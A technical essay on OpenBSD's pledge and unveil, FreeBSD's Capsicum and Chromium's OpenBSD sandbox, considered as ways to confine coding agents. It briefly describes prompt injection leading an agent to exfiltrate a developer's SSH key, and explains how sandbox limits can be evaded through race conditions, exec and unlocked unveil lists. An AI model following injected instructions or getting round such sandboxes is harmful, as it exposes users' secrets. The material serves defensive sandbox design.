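# OpenBSD pledge and unveil and FreeBSD Capsicum as models for sandboxing coding agents

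## What a process sandbox restricts, and who sets the restriction

A process sandbox is a limit that an operating system's kernel enforces on a running program, so that the program can do less than the person who started it. Two free operating systems descended from Berkeley Unix let a program sandbox itself, OpenBSD through the calls pledge and unveil, and FreeBSD through the Capsicum framework. Once the program has started, it gives up access that it will not need again and cannot take that access back.

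Pledge, unveil and Capsicum were designed for ordinary software, such as network tools and web browsers. Coding agents, a newer candidate for these sandboxes, run commands written by a language model on a developer's own machine, alongside her passwords and keys. Whether a sandbox that a program imposes on itself suits a coding agent depends on what the sandbox restricts and who sets the restriction, two questions that are easy to confuse.

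### What a program can reach by default

A developer uses a small converter to turn a text document in her `notes` folder into a web page. Her home directory also contains a folder named `.ssh`, which holds the private key she uses to log in to her employer's servers. The converter doesn't need the key, but an ordinary Unix system lets the converter read it.

A running program is a process, with its own memory and the numeric ID of a user. A process can compute on its own, but to reach a disk, a network or another process it has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. To read a file, it calls `open` with the file's path, and the kernel checks whether that user has permission and returns a file descriptor. The revised version of *The UNIX Time-Sharing System* (Ritchie and Thompson, 1978) describes the descriptor as a small integer that identifies the file in every later call,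 so the process needs the path only to open the file.

Unix assigns file permissions by user. Each file carries its owner's ID and nine bits, which set read, write and execute permission separately for the owner, the group and everyone else. Normally only the developer can read her key, but the converter runs under her ID, so the kernel lets it read the key too. Security researchers call this ambient authority, meaning access that a process has because of the user it runs as, without holding a token for the specific thing accessed. MIT CSAIL's lecture notes *Capabilities and other protection mechanisms* give web cookies as an example outside Unix, since a browser attaches them to requests automatically.

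Sandboxing is meant to remove some of this authority. *A Comparison of Unix Sandboxing Techniques* (Anderson, 2017) illustrates the aim with a word processor taken over by a malicious document. The word processor may still damage the files it was going to write anyway, but it should not be able to search the home directory for private keys.

A Unix program starts another program with two system calls. The first, `fork`, makes a nearly exact copy of the calling process. The second, `exec`, replaces the code and data of that copy with those of the new program. The textbook chapter *Interlude* (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2021) explains that separating the calls is useful because, between them, the first program's code is still running in the new process and can change the conditions under which the second program will start.

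Suppose the developer sends the converter's output to a file, `notes.html`. Her shell forks, and the child process closes its standard output, opens `notes.html` in its place, and then executes the converter, which prints as usual and needs no code for the redirection. The child also has copies of the shell's other descriptors, as FreeBSD documents for `fork`, and it has the developer's user ID, which gives it access to the key. But code that can redirect output between the fork and the converter's execution can also restrict the process at that point. A launcher is a program that starts another program this way and can restrict the new process just before the other program's code begins.

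### What a restriction names

Several vocabularies can express the rule "let the converter do its job and keep it away from the key", some better than others.

pledge applies the coarsest kind of restriction, which is by type of operation. OpenBSD's *pledge(2)* manual page divides the system's services into roughly three dozen groups, each with a short name called a promise, and a program lists the promises it will need. The converter might promise `stdio`, which covers work on files already open, and `rpath`, which covers opening files to read. It then couldn't make a network connection, but it could still read the key, because `rpath` covers every file that the developer may read. A hijacked converter could print the key into `notes.html`, which she might then publish. Freeland (2025), in *Sandbox Your Program Using FreeBSD's Capsicum*, calls such groups "privilege silos", since a program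 that needs one thing from a silo has to take everything else in it.

A sandbox can also restrict paths, as unveil does. The converter makes the `notes` folder visible for reading, which hides the rest of the file system from it, including the key. Somebody therefore has to know every path the program will need. OpenBSD's *unveil* manual says this can be tricky, since programs misbehave badly when files they expect are suddenly missing.

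Capsicum uses neither kind of list and relies instead on the descriptors a process already holds. The converter opens its document and then enters capability mode, in which the kernel blocks it from opening anything by its global name. It holds descriptors only for the document and its output, so nobody has to mention the key to keep the converter from opening it. If the document includes a picture from another folder, the converter can't open the picture unless it already holds a descriptor for that folder or a process outside the sandbox passes one in.

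The choice between pledge and Capsicum matters less for a program this simple. A converter on OpenBSD could open its document first and then promise only `stdio`, which would leave it with much the same access as under Capsicum. Anderson, who is critical of pledge, accepts that the two can enforce the same policy in limited cases. They differ when a program has to keep finding new files as it runs, as a compiler does.

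### Who sets it

The program's own author is the obvious candidate to set the restriction, because the author knows what access the program needs and when it needs it. A self-imposed restriction is a limit that the program's own code requests from the kernel and cannot later lift. A document converter, for example, can load its fonts and settings with full access, then drop that access just before reading the document.

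A launcher sets the restrictions before the converter's first instruction runs, so it has to allow everything the converter needs to start, including shared libraries. Whoever writes the launcher has to find out what those needs are. But a launcher can restrict a converter that doesn't restrict itself.

The third possibility is an administrator, or anyone else who writes a list of permitted operations, paths or hosts for someone else's program. This profile applies whether or not the program cooperates. On Linux, SELinux and AppArmor enforce such profiles across a whole system. Anderson objects that people have to write the same facts twice, once in the program's code and again in a separate policy. The SELinux policy that he and his co-authors examined for the Chromium browser ran to thousands of lines, and he says more modern AppArmor profiles run to hundreds. Developers notice when a profile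 is too tight because something breaks, but a profile that is too loose can leave a hole for years because everything still works.

A launcher can sandbox another program by restricting itself just before it calls `exec`, but only if the restriction survives into the new program. According to FreeBSD's *Capsicum(4)* manual, every later child process inherits capability mode and cannot clear it. With pledge, the launcher can use a second argument, execpromises, to set the promises for the program it goes on to execute. If it leaves that argument out, the new program starts with no pledge at all. Unveiled paths never carry over. OpenBSD chose this deliberately, as it intends unveil to protect the program that calls it and describes removing parts of the file system from arbitrary programs as "a dangerous concept".

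### Capabilities, loosely and strictly

Capsicum is capability-style in the exact sense, though people sometimes describe all three mechanisms that way. A capability is an identifier for an object joined to the operations that its holder may perform on it, a definition that Anderson traces to work by Dennis and Van Horn in the 1960s. It must be unforgeable, and a process can pass it to another process. Unix file descriptors are close to capabilities, but Watson, Anderson and colleagues (2010) point out in *Capsicum* that they are imprecise, because a process that has opened a file only for reading can still use the descriptor to change the file's permissions. Capsicum fixes this by attaching an explicit list of rights to the descriptor. The holder can remove rights from the list and pass the result on, but nobody can add rights to it.

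pledge and unveil have no such object. They share with capabilities the idea that access only ever shrinks, and that is about as far as the likeness goes. A pledged converter still asks for a file by its path, and the kernel still consults the user ID; it then consults a second record attached to the process as well. The converter has nothing in its hands that stands for "read this one document" and that it could give to a helper. (It could pass an ordinary descriptor, if its promises allow that, but pledge does not add a list of rights to the descriptor.)

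The word "capability" has another meaning on Linux, which causes confusion. POSIX capabilities, named after a draft standard that its sponsors withdrew, are portions of the superuser's power. The Linux manual page *capabilities(7)* lists several dozen. A process with `CAP_KILL` can send signals to other users' processes, and `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` covers so much that the same page calls it "the new root". These capabilities belong to a thread and do not refer to any particular file. According to Freeland, they expand what an unprivileged process may do, whereas pledge narrows it. They have little to do with the present problem, because the converter runs as an ordinary user with no POSIX capabilities and can still read the key.

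### Earlier attempts, as Anderson judged them in 2017

Anderson's comparison is the fullest account of how these designs developed in Unix. He is also one of Capsicum's designers, which affects his verdicts more than his history.

Early successes in sandboxing reused the ordinary permission system. The OpenSSH login server splits into two processes, and the one that handles users who haven't yet logged in switches to an unprivileged user ID and an empty root directory. By one account, this worked because the aim was to protect the system and its users from one another, which is what user IDs are for, and because the server already ran as the superuser and so could make the switch. A browser meets neither condition. To use the same method on Linux, Chromium's developers had to ship part of the browser as a program that runs with superuser rights, even though the goal was to improve security.

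Other sandboxing tools, from around 2000, intercepted system calls and compared their arguments with a list. A program could evade them by changing what a call referred to after the check but before the kernel acted on it. Suppose the list permits `notes/today.txt`. A hostile converter asks to open that path, waits for the check to pass, and has another of its threads overwrite the path in memory with the path of the key before the kernel reads it. Copying the path somewhere safe first doesn't fully help, because the converter can swap the file for a symbolic link to the key in the same interval. OpenBSD had a tool of this kind, systrace, and removed it in 2016.

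Linux's seccomp began in 2005 with a mode that lets a process only read and write files already open, return from a signal handler, and exit. Few real programs can run under that restriction. Chromium needed over a thousand lines of security-critical assembly code to pass its other requests to a helper outside the sandbox. Later versions let programmers write their own filters, and Anderson shows how easy it is to get these wrong, using a filter that blocks `open` but permits `openat`, which can do the same job. He adds that a complete Linux sandbox also needs namespaces, which give a process its own private view of the system, and that creating them takes superuser rights. The claim about superuser rights was already too strong when he made it. According to *capabilities(7)*, a process has needed no privilege to create a user namespace since Linux 3.8, and from inside one it can create the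 other kinds, provided the administrator has left the feature on.

Anderson is harshest about pledge, which he ranks as a mitigation against "unskilled adversaries". His two main complaints are that the promise to write files covers every file the user can write, and that a process allowed to execute programs could shed its restrictions by executing one. Both were fair in 2017. The call's second argument was then still a list of paths, according to an early version of OpenBSD's *pledge* manual, and Anderson notes that it was marked unavailable. OpenBSD has since addressed the first complaint with unveil, which arrived in release 6.4, and the second with execpromises, which already appears in the *pledge* manual for OpenBSD 6.5. Setting execpromises is optional, however, so a process that may execute other programs can still shed its restrictions that way if its author never set them.

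### Coding agents, and two different threats

A coding agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program called the harness. The model only takes in text and produces text. The harness sends it the developer's request and the contents of files, then carries out the tool calls that the model writes in reply. Many of these calls are shell commands, and the harness runs each one in a tool process, which it starts with `fork` and `exec` as a shell would. The tool process runs under the developer's user ID unless something intervenes, such as the sandboxes that mainstream agents include. In a prompt injection attack, somebody plants an instruction in a web page, a bug report or a source code comment. The model reads the instruction while working and follows it as though it came from the developer. The next command might then read the developer's SSH key and send it to the attacker's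 server.

A sandbox may face either of two situations, and the converter can illustrate both. In the first, the converter's author meant well but left a bug in the code that reads documents. A malicious document exploits the bug, and from then on the attacker controls the process. Self-restriction works in this case because the author's code runs before the attacker takes control. By the time the document arrives, the converter has already given up access to the key, and the attacker cannot use the process to get it back.

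In the other, the converter is hostile from the start. Somebody published it to steal keys, and it will never call pledge, or will call it only after the theft. The restriction has to come earlier, from a launcher or an administrator. Capsicum allows this in principle. capsicum-linux (2015), the blog of a project to bring the framework to Linux, notes that a program can receive its capabilities from a parent process, which is useful when the program is "untrusted from its inception".

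The designers of browser sandboxes had the first situation in mind. A browser has to interpret pages, scripts, images and video from unvetted sources, so Chromium's developers moved this work into separate processes with less access, as Watson and colleagues describe. The main one is the renderer, which uses the browser makers' own code to parse and run web pages. A script in a page may well be hostile from the start, but it makes no system calls of its own. It can do only what the browser's interpreter offers, and the operating-system sandbox matters only if the script breaks the interpreter.

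A shell command has no such interpreter around it. If injected text leads a model to write a command that prints the key, the tool process makes the system calls directly, and no program involved has a bug. `cat`, the standard Unix tool for printing a file, would be working as intended, and even a version that restricted itself to reading files would still need permission to read any file the user names. The harness is more like the browser. Its code is not malicious and is already running before any hostile text arrives, so it can restrict a tool process before `exec`.

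## How OpenBSD's pledge and unveil work

A harness that restricts a tool process just before `exec` needs limits that persist after the new program starts. OpenBSD's developers built pledge and unveil mainly for programs that restrict themselves. The manual only briefly covers programs that launch and restrict others, and the kernel source contradicts it on one point. This section describes what the two calls do inside a single program before explaining that contradiction.

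### Promises

`pledge` takes two strings of promise names separated by spaces. The first string, `promises`, binds the process that makes the call, and the second holds the execpromises. Passing `NULL` in either place leaves the current setting alone. Of the promises in OpenBSD's current manual page, dated May 2026, these matter most here:

| Promise | What it lets a process do |
|---|---|
| `stdio` | Manage its memory, read and write descriptors that are already open, create pipes, read the clock |
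| `rpath` | Follow paths, look up a file's details, open files for reading |
| `wpath` | Open files for writing |
| `cpath` | Create and remove files |
| `inet` | Use internet sockets, for incoming and outgoing connections |
| `dns` | Look up host names |
| `proc` | Fork, send signals to other processes, change priorities |
| `exec` | Execute another program |
| `unveil` | Call `unveil` |
| `prot_exec` | Make memory executable, as a just-in-time compiler must |

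A process that pledges the empty string can make no system call except to exit, which is enough if it only computes on memory it shares with another process. A process can look up domain names without the `inet` promise, because the kernel provides a special kind of socket for this. Passing open file descriptors between processes requires two other promises, `sendfd` to send and `recvfd` to receive, and neither covers directory descriptors. A pledged process therefore can't give a helper access to a whole directory this way, although a process under Capsicum can.

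A later `pledge` call can drop promises but never add them. If a process asks for one it has given up, the call fails and the old set stays in force. Programs use this to tighten their limits once they know what they have to do. Beck's 2018 talk *Pledge, and Unveil, in OpenBSD* gives the example of `nc`, a general tool for making network connections. It starts with a broad set of promises, determines which operation the user wants, and for an ordinary TCP connection reduces the set to `stdio inet`.

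A program split into several processes can limit each one to the promises it needs. The time daemon `ntpd` runs as three processes. One exchanges packets with time servers under `stdio inet`, another looks up the servers' names under `stdio dns`, and the master process holds the `settime` promise. An attacker who takes over the process that exchanges packets can't use it to set the clock or open a file.

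### What happens on a violation

In most cases the kernel kills a process that breaks its pledge. It sends the process an uncatchable SIGABRT signal and, if possible, writes a core file for debugging. Beck lists it as a feature that pledge violations don't return errors. A developer who forgets a promise finds out the first time the program needs it, and an attacker who breaks the pledge can't try again from the same process. The system's accounting log marks the killed process with a `P`.

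With the `error` promise, a forbidden operation instead fails with ENOSYS and the process keeps running. Developers use it to find out which promises a program needs. *Tips on using OpenBSD's pledge and unveil in perl scripts* recommends pledging `error` and then reading the missing promises from the system log. This blog post, from the time of OpenBSD 7.5, is one of the few accounts by an ordinary user. However, `error` also lets a hijacked process stay alive and keep testing what its pledge permits.

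### What unveil adds

By 2018 OpenBSD had pledged Chromium's processes, but some of them still needed `rpath` to read files, and a browser couldn't use an empty root directory to keep files out of reach, as OpenSSH does. Beck complained that a compromised browser "could still go after my ssh keys".

The first call to `unveil` hides everything but the path it names, and further calls add more paths, each with a string of permissions:

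| Flag | What the process may do at the path | Related promises |
|---|---|---|
| `r` | Read | `rpath` |
| `w` | Write, change a file's attributes, connect to a local socket there | `wpath`, `fattr`, `chown` |
| `x` | Execute | `exec` |
| `c` | Create and remove | `cpath`, `dpath`, `unix` |

An unveil violation makes the call fail without killing the process. If the path lies outside everything on the list, the error is ENOENT, the usual one for a file that doesn't exist, so the process can't distinguish a hidden file from a missing one. If the path is on the list but the flags don't permit the operation, the error is EACCES, "permission denied", and the process can tell that something is there.

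Unveiling a directory gives access to everything beneath it, unless a more specific entry covers part of the tree. The kernel code in Beck (2022), in *kern_unveil.c*, also lets a program block access to part of a directory it has unveiled by giving that part an empty permission string. For example, if a program unveils a home directory with `r` and the `.ssh` folder inside it with an empty string, every file in `.ssh` seems not to exist. If a program instead lists a single file with an empty string, the kernel refuses access with EACCES. The same code limits a process to 128 directories and 128 individual names.

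When a process unveils a directory, the kernel records that specific directory, so if someone deletes it and creates another with the same name, the replacement is hidden from the process. The kernel records a file by its name within the containing directory, so the entry still works after another program replaces the file. This suits logs, which system tools regularly rename and replace with new files.

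A process can add paths to its unveil list, but it can't add promises to its pledge. The manual lists an error for attempts to increase permissions, but Beck's code disables the check that would stop a process from adding permissions to a path already on the list. The restriction becomes permanent only when the program locks the list, either by calling `unveil(NULL, NULL)` or by making a pledge that leaves out the `unveil` promise. Until then, an attacker who controls the process can unveil the files it has hidden.

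### A log reader

Consider a small program that reads its configuration from `/etc` and then prints logs from one directory:

```c
#include <err.h>
#include <fcntl.h>
#include <unistd.h>

int
main(void)
{
	int conf;

	conf = open("/etc/logview.conf", O_RDONLY);
	if (conf == -1)
		err(1, "open");
	if (unveil("/var/log/app", "r") == -1)
		err(1, "unveil");
	if (pledge("stdio rpath", NULL) == -1)
		err(1, "pledge");

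	/* parse conf, then open and print the logs it names */
	return 0;
}
```

The reader opens its configuration first and parses it last. A bug in the parser therefore gives an attacker a process that has already lost nearly everything. Each line below shows what one further call would do if the program made it after the pledge:

| Later call | Result |
|---|---|
| `read(conf, buf, n)` | Works: the descriptor is already open |
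| `open("/etc/logview.conf", O_RDONLY)` | Fails with ENOENT: the path is now hidden |
| `open("/var/log/app/today.log", O_RDONLY)` | Works |
| `open("/var/log/app/today.log", O_WRONLY)` | The kernel kills the process: no `wpath` |
| `open("/home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519", O_RDONLY)` | Fails with ENOENT |
| `socket(AF_INET, SOCK_STREAM, 0)` | The kernel kills the process: no `inet` |
| `execl("/bin/sh", "sh", NULL)` | The kernel kills the process: no `exec` |
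| `unveil("/home", "r")` | The kernel kills the process: no `unveil` |
| `pledge("stdio rpath inet", NULL)` | Returns an error; the old promises stay |
| `pledge("stdio", NULL)` | Works; opening another log would now kill the process |

Trying to write to a log violates both restrictions, but pledge acts first and kills the program. If the program's promises had also included `wpath`, unveil would have refused the call with EACCES and the program would have kept running.

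The order of the three opening steps matters too. If the reader called `unveil` before opening its configuration, the configuration would seem to be missing. If it pledged `stdio rpath` first, the kernel would kill it when it called `unveil`.

Neither list blocks access to `/etc/localtime`, which the reader never unveiled. The C library has to read this file to print times in the local time zone. The kernel lets the library open it and a few other fixed system files through an internal call that unveil can't block.

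### What survives exec

`fork` copies both restrictions into the child process. Beck's code duplicates the list of unveiled paths, along with the lock.

A program started through `exec` begins with the launcher's execpromises as its pledge, or with no pledge if the launcher set none, as the manual says and OpenBSD's *kern_exec.c* (2021) confirms. The code also leaves the execpromises in place, so the same limit applies again if the new program executes another.

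The sources disagree about whether unveil restrictions survive `execve`, the system call behind `exec`. According to the current manual, the new program runs "without any unveils". But in the 2021 source, and in OpenBSD's *kern_exec.c* from January 2025, the kernel discards the unveiled paths only when execpromises are not set. When they are set, it installs the new promises and leaves the paths unchanged. The line that clears the paths is below a row of XXXs, which programmers usually use to mark code that needs another look.

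| The launcher | Promises in the new program | Unveiled paths in the new program |
|---|---|---|
| did not set execpromises | None | None |
| set execpromises | The execpromises | None according to the 2026 manual; kept according to the 2021 and January 2025 source |

According to the documentation, unveiled paths never carry over across `exec`, but for at least part of unveil's life the kernel has not followed this rule. At least one tool, a small launcher, seems to depend on the exception. Its manual, *UNVEILRO(1)*, describes running any command with a read-only view of the file system, which would hardly work if the paths always vanished at `exec`.

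When OpenBSD first added unveil, the log entry listed carrying the paths across both `fork` and `exec` as work still to do. Slides that OpenBSD published the following year describe the paths as surviving only `fork`, and the behaviour across `exec` as "still in flux". The manual's current wording may reflect a kernel change made after January 2025, or it may state a policy that the code doesn't enforce.

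A launcher's author can rely on execpromises, but shouldn't assume that unveiled paths will either carry over to the new program or be cleared. A program that inherits them may fail to find its own libraries or settings. If it also inherits the lock, its own call to `unveil` fails, so it can't repair the list. *UNVEILRO(1)* therefore advises against running programs that already use pledge or unveil.

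Execpromises can conflict with the promises a program requests for itself. If a launcher starts `nc` with only `stdio` in its execpromises, the kernel rejects `nc`'s usual, broader pledge as an attempt to gain promises, and `nc` presumably quits, as the log reader would. If the launcher adds `error` to the execpromises, the kernel ignores the request for more promises and reports success, and `nc` runs until an operation fails with ENOSYS. The manual recommends `error` for this conflict between a parent and a child.

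The other complication is setuid programs, which run with the powers of the file's owner, often the superuser. The kernel won't start one when execpromises are set. Beck describes `ping` as a setuid program on OpenBSD, so a launcher that sets execpromises can't run it, whatever promises it grants.

In 2018 Beck called execpromises "not easy to use today" and thought that they needed combining with unveil. His long-term goal was a `pledge` command that would take a list of paths, a list of promises and any other command to run under them, and he wondered aloud about using it on a whole software build. He expected that to be some way off. (A later reimplementation of pledge for Linux does include such a command.)

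### From tame to everyday use

pledge began in 2015 as a call named `tame`, which OpenBSD's developers renamed before it first shipped, in release 5.9. It included one promise tied to a place in the file system: `tmppath`, for programs that needed temporary files in `/tmp`. Theo de Raadt, who leads the project, explains in the commit message with which OpenBSD (2026) removed `tmppath` that he and Beck invented unveil after they and others failed to extend that promise to general use.

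unveil arrived in the source tree switched off, so that developers could experiment before anybody depended on it. Beck wanted to see it work on Chromium before calling the design right. It shipped in release 6.4, in 2018, still with some leaks. Every parent directory of an unveiled path was open to inspection, for example, until OpenBSD tightened the rule in 6.5 with help from the people who maintain its ports.

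Use of unveil grew quickly in the base system, the programs that come with OpenBSD itself. Beck counted about 40 programs using it at the time of his talk, many with a single line that exposed only `/dev`. For release 6.6, in October 2019, the number was 77, according to an OpenBSD figure quoted in a review of unveil by isopenbsdsecu.re, a website that assesses the system's defences. A 2019 list in OpenBSD's slides includes `ps`, `passwd` and `ntpd`. By then, almost every program in the base system used pledge, according to the same website.

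Those unveil counts are old. OpenBSD's developers have since added both calls to three more network utilities, `ypmatch`, `ypwhich` and `yppoll`, according to the changelog for the development version. *A Measurement Study on the Adoption of Pledges and Unveils* (Ruohonen, Sierszecki and Tiwari, 2026) tracks the adoption of both calls over time.

### Coarse promises, chosen by hand

Widespread use doesn't mean that every program is tightly restricted. In December 2019, isopenbsdsecu.re searched the source for programs that could both use the network and write or create files. One result was `cvs`, a version-control tool whose pledge also allows it to start and execute other programs. The search probably overstates the problem because it excluded programs only if the line containing the pledge mentioned unveil. It would still include a program that had already unveiled a few paths and then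 locked the list by leaving `unveil` out of its pledge. `cvs` still belongs in the results because its pledge sets no execpromises for the programs it executes.

Freeland's objection to "privilege silos" concerns the promises themselves, and some do allow more than a programmer might expect. The `unix` promise lets a process create a socket for communicating with other programs on the same machine, and it can do so at any path, even without the `wpath` promise. Unveil can restrict the paths, but only if the programmer thinks to use it.

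BCHS, a project that promotes writing web applications in C on OpenBSD, defends pledge's coarse promises. A web application that stores its data in SQLite has to create, read, write and lock files, and one short line of promises covers all of that. BCHS's *why pledge(2)* argues that this is the best practical compromise between simplicity for the developer and security coverage. The argument is persuasive for developers who would otherwise write no sandbox, but it helps less when a program's one broad promise also allows access to the data an attacker wants.

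Choosing restrictions by hand also leads to mistakes. *Tips on using OpenBSD's pledge and unveil in perl scripts* warns that a misspelled promise makes the whole call fail, so a script that doesn't check the result runs with no pledge. Unveil is harder to debug because a hidden file looks like a missing one. *Tips* describes unveiling the root directory, checking whether the fault went away, and then narrowing the paths by trial and error. This showed that some scripts needed the shell, `/bin/sh`, which Perl had been running implicitly.

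The kernel code has also had faults, several of which were found in 2026. After a report from David Leadbeater, de Raadt fixed the way pledge checked the paths of certain special files. He compared the flaw to a race between checking a path and using it, which was the weakness of the older tools that matched system calls against a list. The same week, OpenBSD's *025 unveil mount.patch* (2026) corrected unveil lookups that could go wrong when a path crossed from one mounted file system to another.

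Leadbeater's report also prompted the developers to remove `tmppath`. They cleared it from the base system in about two weeks and fixed the 18 ports that used it. OpenBSD's *018 pledgepaths.patch* (2026) applied the change to release 7.8. A program that still requests `tmppath` now gets an error from pledge, and if it ignores the error, it runs without the restrictions it requested. The usual replacement is to unveil `/tmp` with `rwc` and promise `rpath wpath cpath`. The path restriction then comes from unveil, so if a program skips that step, its file promises cover the whole disk.

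OpenBSD 7.9 closed an older exception. According to the 7.8 manual, any pledged program could open the time-zone files directly, even without `rpath`, and other promises allowed similar access to other system files. The internal library call that serves the log reader's time-zone lookup has replaced this direct access. *A quick look at __pledge_open(2)* (2026) recounts how an outsider tried to use the new call to escape a sandbox and failed because the kernel accepts only a fixed set of paths.

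## Chromium on OpenBSD

Beck treated Chromium as the test of unveil's design. A browser is much harder to sandbox than a log reader because it needs fonts, a graphics card, a camera, the network and the user's downloads, and it runs scripts written by strangers. The OpenBSD port of Chromium uses both pledge and unveil, with different limits for each kind of process.

### One browser, several processes

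Besides the renderers, Chromium has a main process that manages the windows and the user's profile, and other processes for graphics, networking, sound and cameras. The split is meant to keep a bug in a renderer from giving an attacker the whole browser. The attacker usually needs a second bug to reach a process with more access. Averlon's *CVE-2026-14095* describes such a bug in Chrome before version 150.0.7871.47. It could let an attacker who had already compromised the renderer escape the sandbox. But all these processes run under the same user ID, so the split protects little until the kernel restricts each one separately.

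### Preparation before the restrictions

Robert Nagy maintains the patches that make Chromium run on OpenBSD. FreeBSD's port has used the same patches since 2022 (Ladan, 2022), so FreeBSD's source tree also contains the OpenBSD sandbox. The copy dated 4 July 2025 is a single 400-line file that Chromium's processes run as they start (FreeBSD, 2025).

The code first collects information that the process won't be able to get later. It queries the kernel for the amount of memory, the number of processors and the processor's model. A related FreeBSD patch (2025) adds variables, under the comment "pledge(2)", that seem to store some of the results. A renderer also loads the system's font configuration.

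Before calling unveil, the main process sets up the user's certificate store in `~/.pki`, which won't work afterward, according to a comment in the code. It also creates its cache directory and `~/.local/share/applications`. These directories presumably have to exist first because unveil records the directory itself, not just its name.

Next, the code limits how much memory each process except the main one can use for data. A limit on the whole address space would stop more exploits, according to another comment, but WebAssembly and V8, Chromium's JavaScript engine, need too much address space for that.

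The process then unveils its paths and finally makes its pledge. The code never locks the unveil list with a separate call. It relies on the pledge to do so, by leaving out the `unveil` promise. In the July 2025 source, the limits are:

| Process | Promises | Visible paths |
|---|---|---|
| Main | Read from `pledge.main` | Read from `unveil.main` |
| Renderer | `stdio rpath flock prot_exec recvfd sendfd ps` | `/dev/null`, for reading |
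| Graphics, and AI models run on the device | `stdio drm inet rpath flock cpath wpath prot_exec recvfd sendfd tmppath unix` | Read from `unveil.gpu` |
| Network | Read from `pledge.utility_network` | Read from `unveil.utility_network` |
| Audio | Read from `pledge.utility_audio` | Read from `unveil.utility_audio` |
| Video capture | Read from `pledge.utility_video` | Read from `unveil.utility_video` |
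| General utility and service | `stdio rpath cpath wpath fattr flock sendfd recvfd prot_exec` | `/dev/null`, for reading |
| Plugins, if the build includes them | `stdio rpath prot_exec recvfd sendfd` | `/dev/null`, for reading |
| Any other type | None | `/dev/null`, for reading |

The port adds some of these divisions. For example, the patch set (FreeBSD, 2025) adds a separate sandbox type for video capture on OpenBSD.

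### What a hijacked renderer can do

The renderer has six promises besides the basic `stdio`. `recvfd` lets it receive a file that the main process has opened for it, and `sendfd` lets it pass descriptors back. `flock` lets it lock files, which SQLite needs, according to a comment.

V8 compiles scripts into machine code as they run, so the renderer needs `prot_exec`. An attacker can use the same promise to run their own machine code, though the pledge still limits that code's system calls. The `ps` promise lets the renderer inspect other processes on the machine, but it isn't clear from the code why a renderer needs this.

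The last promise, `rpath`, made Beck fear for his SSH keys in 2018. But the renderer has unveiled only `/dev/null`, so it cannot read the keys.

This makes `rpath` nearly harmless, apart from the few fixed system files that unveil doesn't block. Keeping the promise also means that when a library looks for a file, the lookup fails and the page can keep running, whereas without `rpath` the kernel would kill the renderer at the first attempt.

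The renderer can't connect to an attacker's server, start a shell or create a file, because it lacks the `inet`, `exec` and `cpath` promises. It can still send requests to the browser's other processes, as it does when a page loads an image. Those processes have to check each request, because pledge and unveil can't distinguish legitimate requests from hostile ones.

The graphics process has much broader promises, including `inet`, which the code also doesn't explain. The general utility process's promises allow it to create and write files, but it too can access only `/dev/null`, so it has nowhere to create them.

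The restriction in the table's last row is weaker than it looks. A process of any other type can access only `/dev/null`, but the code logs an error instead of making a pledge for it. This leaves the unveil list unlocked, so an attacker who controls the process can lift the path limits.

### Profiles in /etc/chromium

Chromium's code labels the main process `kNoSandbox`, because on other systems the browser leaves it unrestricted. On OpenBSD the main process makes both calls, using lists that it reads from text files in `/etc/chromium`. An unveil file has a path and its permissions on each line:

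```
# the format, not the port's actual list
/etc/fonts        r
~/Downloads       rwc
XDG_CONFIG_HOME   rwc
```

The code replaces `~` with the user's home directory. It also looks up environment variables that begin with `XDG_`, which users can set to change where their settings or cache are stored. FreeBSD's copy from May 2025 doesn't yet support these variables.

An administrator can edit the files in `/etc/chromium` without recompiling the browser, so the main process restricts itself using a profile that somebody else may have written. The kernel doesn't read these files. Unlike an AppArmor profile, they take effect only because Chromium's code reads them and calls `pledge` and `unveil`.

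The port sensibly puts the renderer's limits in compiled code and the main process's limits in files. A renderer needs much the same access on every machine, and the developers can work out what that is. The main process's needs depend more on the user, who may keep her downloads on another disk or want to open web pages she is writing. Coding agents have a similar split, since a harness's author can't know where each developer keeps her projects.

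A draft unveil list for Firefox gives some idea of what Chromium's `unveil.main` contains. OpenBSD developer joshua stein (jcs) proposed it in 2019 in *enhance sandbox on OpenBSD with unveil()*, and a colleague recalled, without being certain, that he had taken the path lists straight from the Chromium port. The list for Firefox's main process leaves out `~/.ssh`. It gives read and write access to `~/Downloads`, `/tmp` and the browser's own settings, and mostly read-only access to fonts, libraries and desktop themes.

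If Chromium's list is similar, an attacker who reaches the main process still can't open the SSH keys from there. But if `pledge.main` includes `exec`, any program that the main process executes starts without pledge or unveil restrictions, because the code sets no execpromises. The attacker would then need an executable among the visible paths that could read the keys.

The port has kept this arrangement. Version 157 still installs all nine files that the 2025 source reads, according to the README and file list reproduced in openports.pl's *The www/chromium port*. It also installs a new one, `unveil.cdm`. A CDM, or content decryption module, is the part of a browser that decrypts copy-protected video.

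The new file probably dates from January 2026, when stein (2026) quoted a commit that let the Chromium port play protected video through a module called OpenWV. According to openports.pl's *The multimedia/openwv port*, users must put a private key file in `/etc/openwv` before the module will work. Under the 2025 code, a decryption process would have had access only to `/dev/null`, so `unveil.cdm` presumably makes the module and its key visible. There is no matching `pledge.cdm`, so if the process calls `pledge`, its promises must be in the compiled code, as they were for the graphics process.

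### When a call fails

In the 2025 source, most errors in unveil stop the process, but errors in pledge don't:

| Problem | What the process does |
|---|---|
| An unveil file is missing | Exits |
| A line in an unveil file has no permissions | Exits |
| The kernel rejects a path from an unveil file | Exits |
| An `XDG_` variable is not set | Logs an error and skips the line |
| A pledge file is missing | Logs an error and continues |
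| The kernel rejects a pledge | Logs an error and continues |

The function that makes the pledge reports failure to its caller, but the caller ignores the result and reports that the sandbox started successfully. If the first pledge fails, the process runs with no limit on its system calls, and its unveil list stays unlocked.

OpenBSD's removal of `tmppath` in 2026 shows how this could happen. The graphics process's promises in the 2025 build include `tmppath`, which current kernels reject. On such a kernel, that build's graphics process would start with no pledge, and the only sign would be a line in a log. OpenBSD's developers fixed the ports that used `tmppath`, presumably including Chromium. That would correct the list of promises but not the way the code handles a failed call. The README for version 157 doesn't mention failed calls, so it's unclear whether the port still ignores them.

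The pledge files also make mistakes easy, because the 2025 code passes each line to the kernel as a separate pledge. The code skips comments in unveil files but not in pledge files. If an administrator added a comment at the top of a pledge file, the kernel would reject it as an unknown promise, the code would stop reading, and the process would run with no pledge. A blank line pledges the empty string, so the kernel kills the process at its next system call.

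Chromium would be safer if it exited when pledge fails, because users would notice that it didn't start. Without its pledge, the browser still works normally, as does a program under one of Anderson's loose profiles.

### What users lose

Some browser extensions make system calls that the port's promises don't cover. According to the README, this happens occasionally. The kernel then logs the violation, including the promise and the system call, and the user sees an "Oops" error page in the tab. The log entry helps users who know to check the log.

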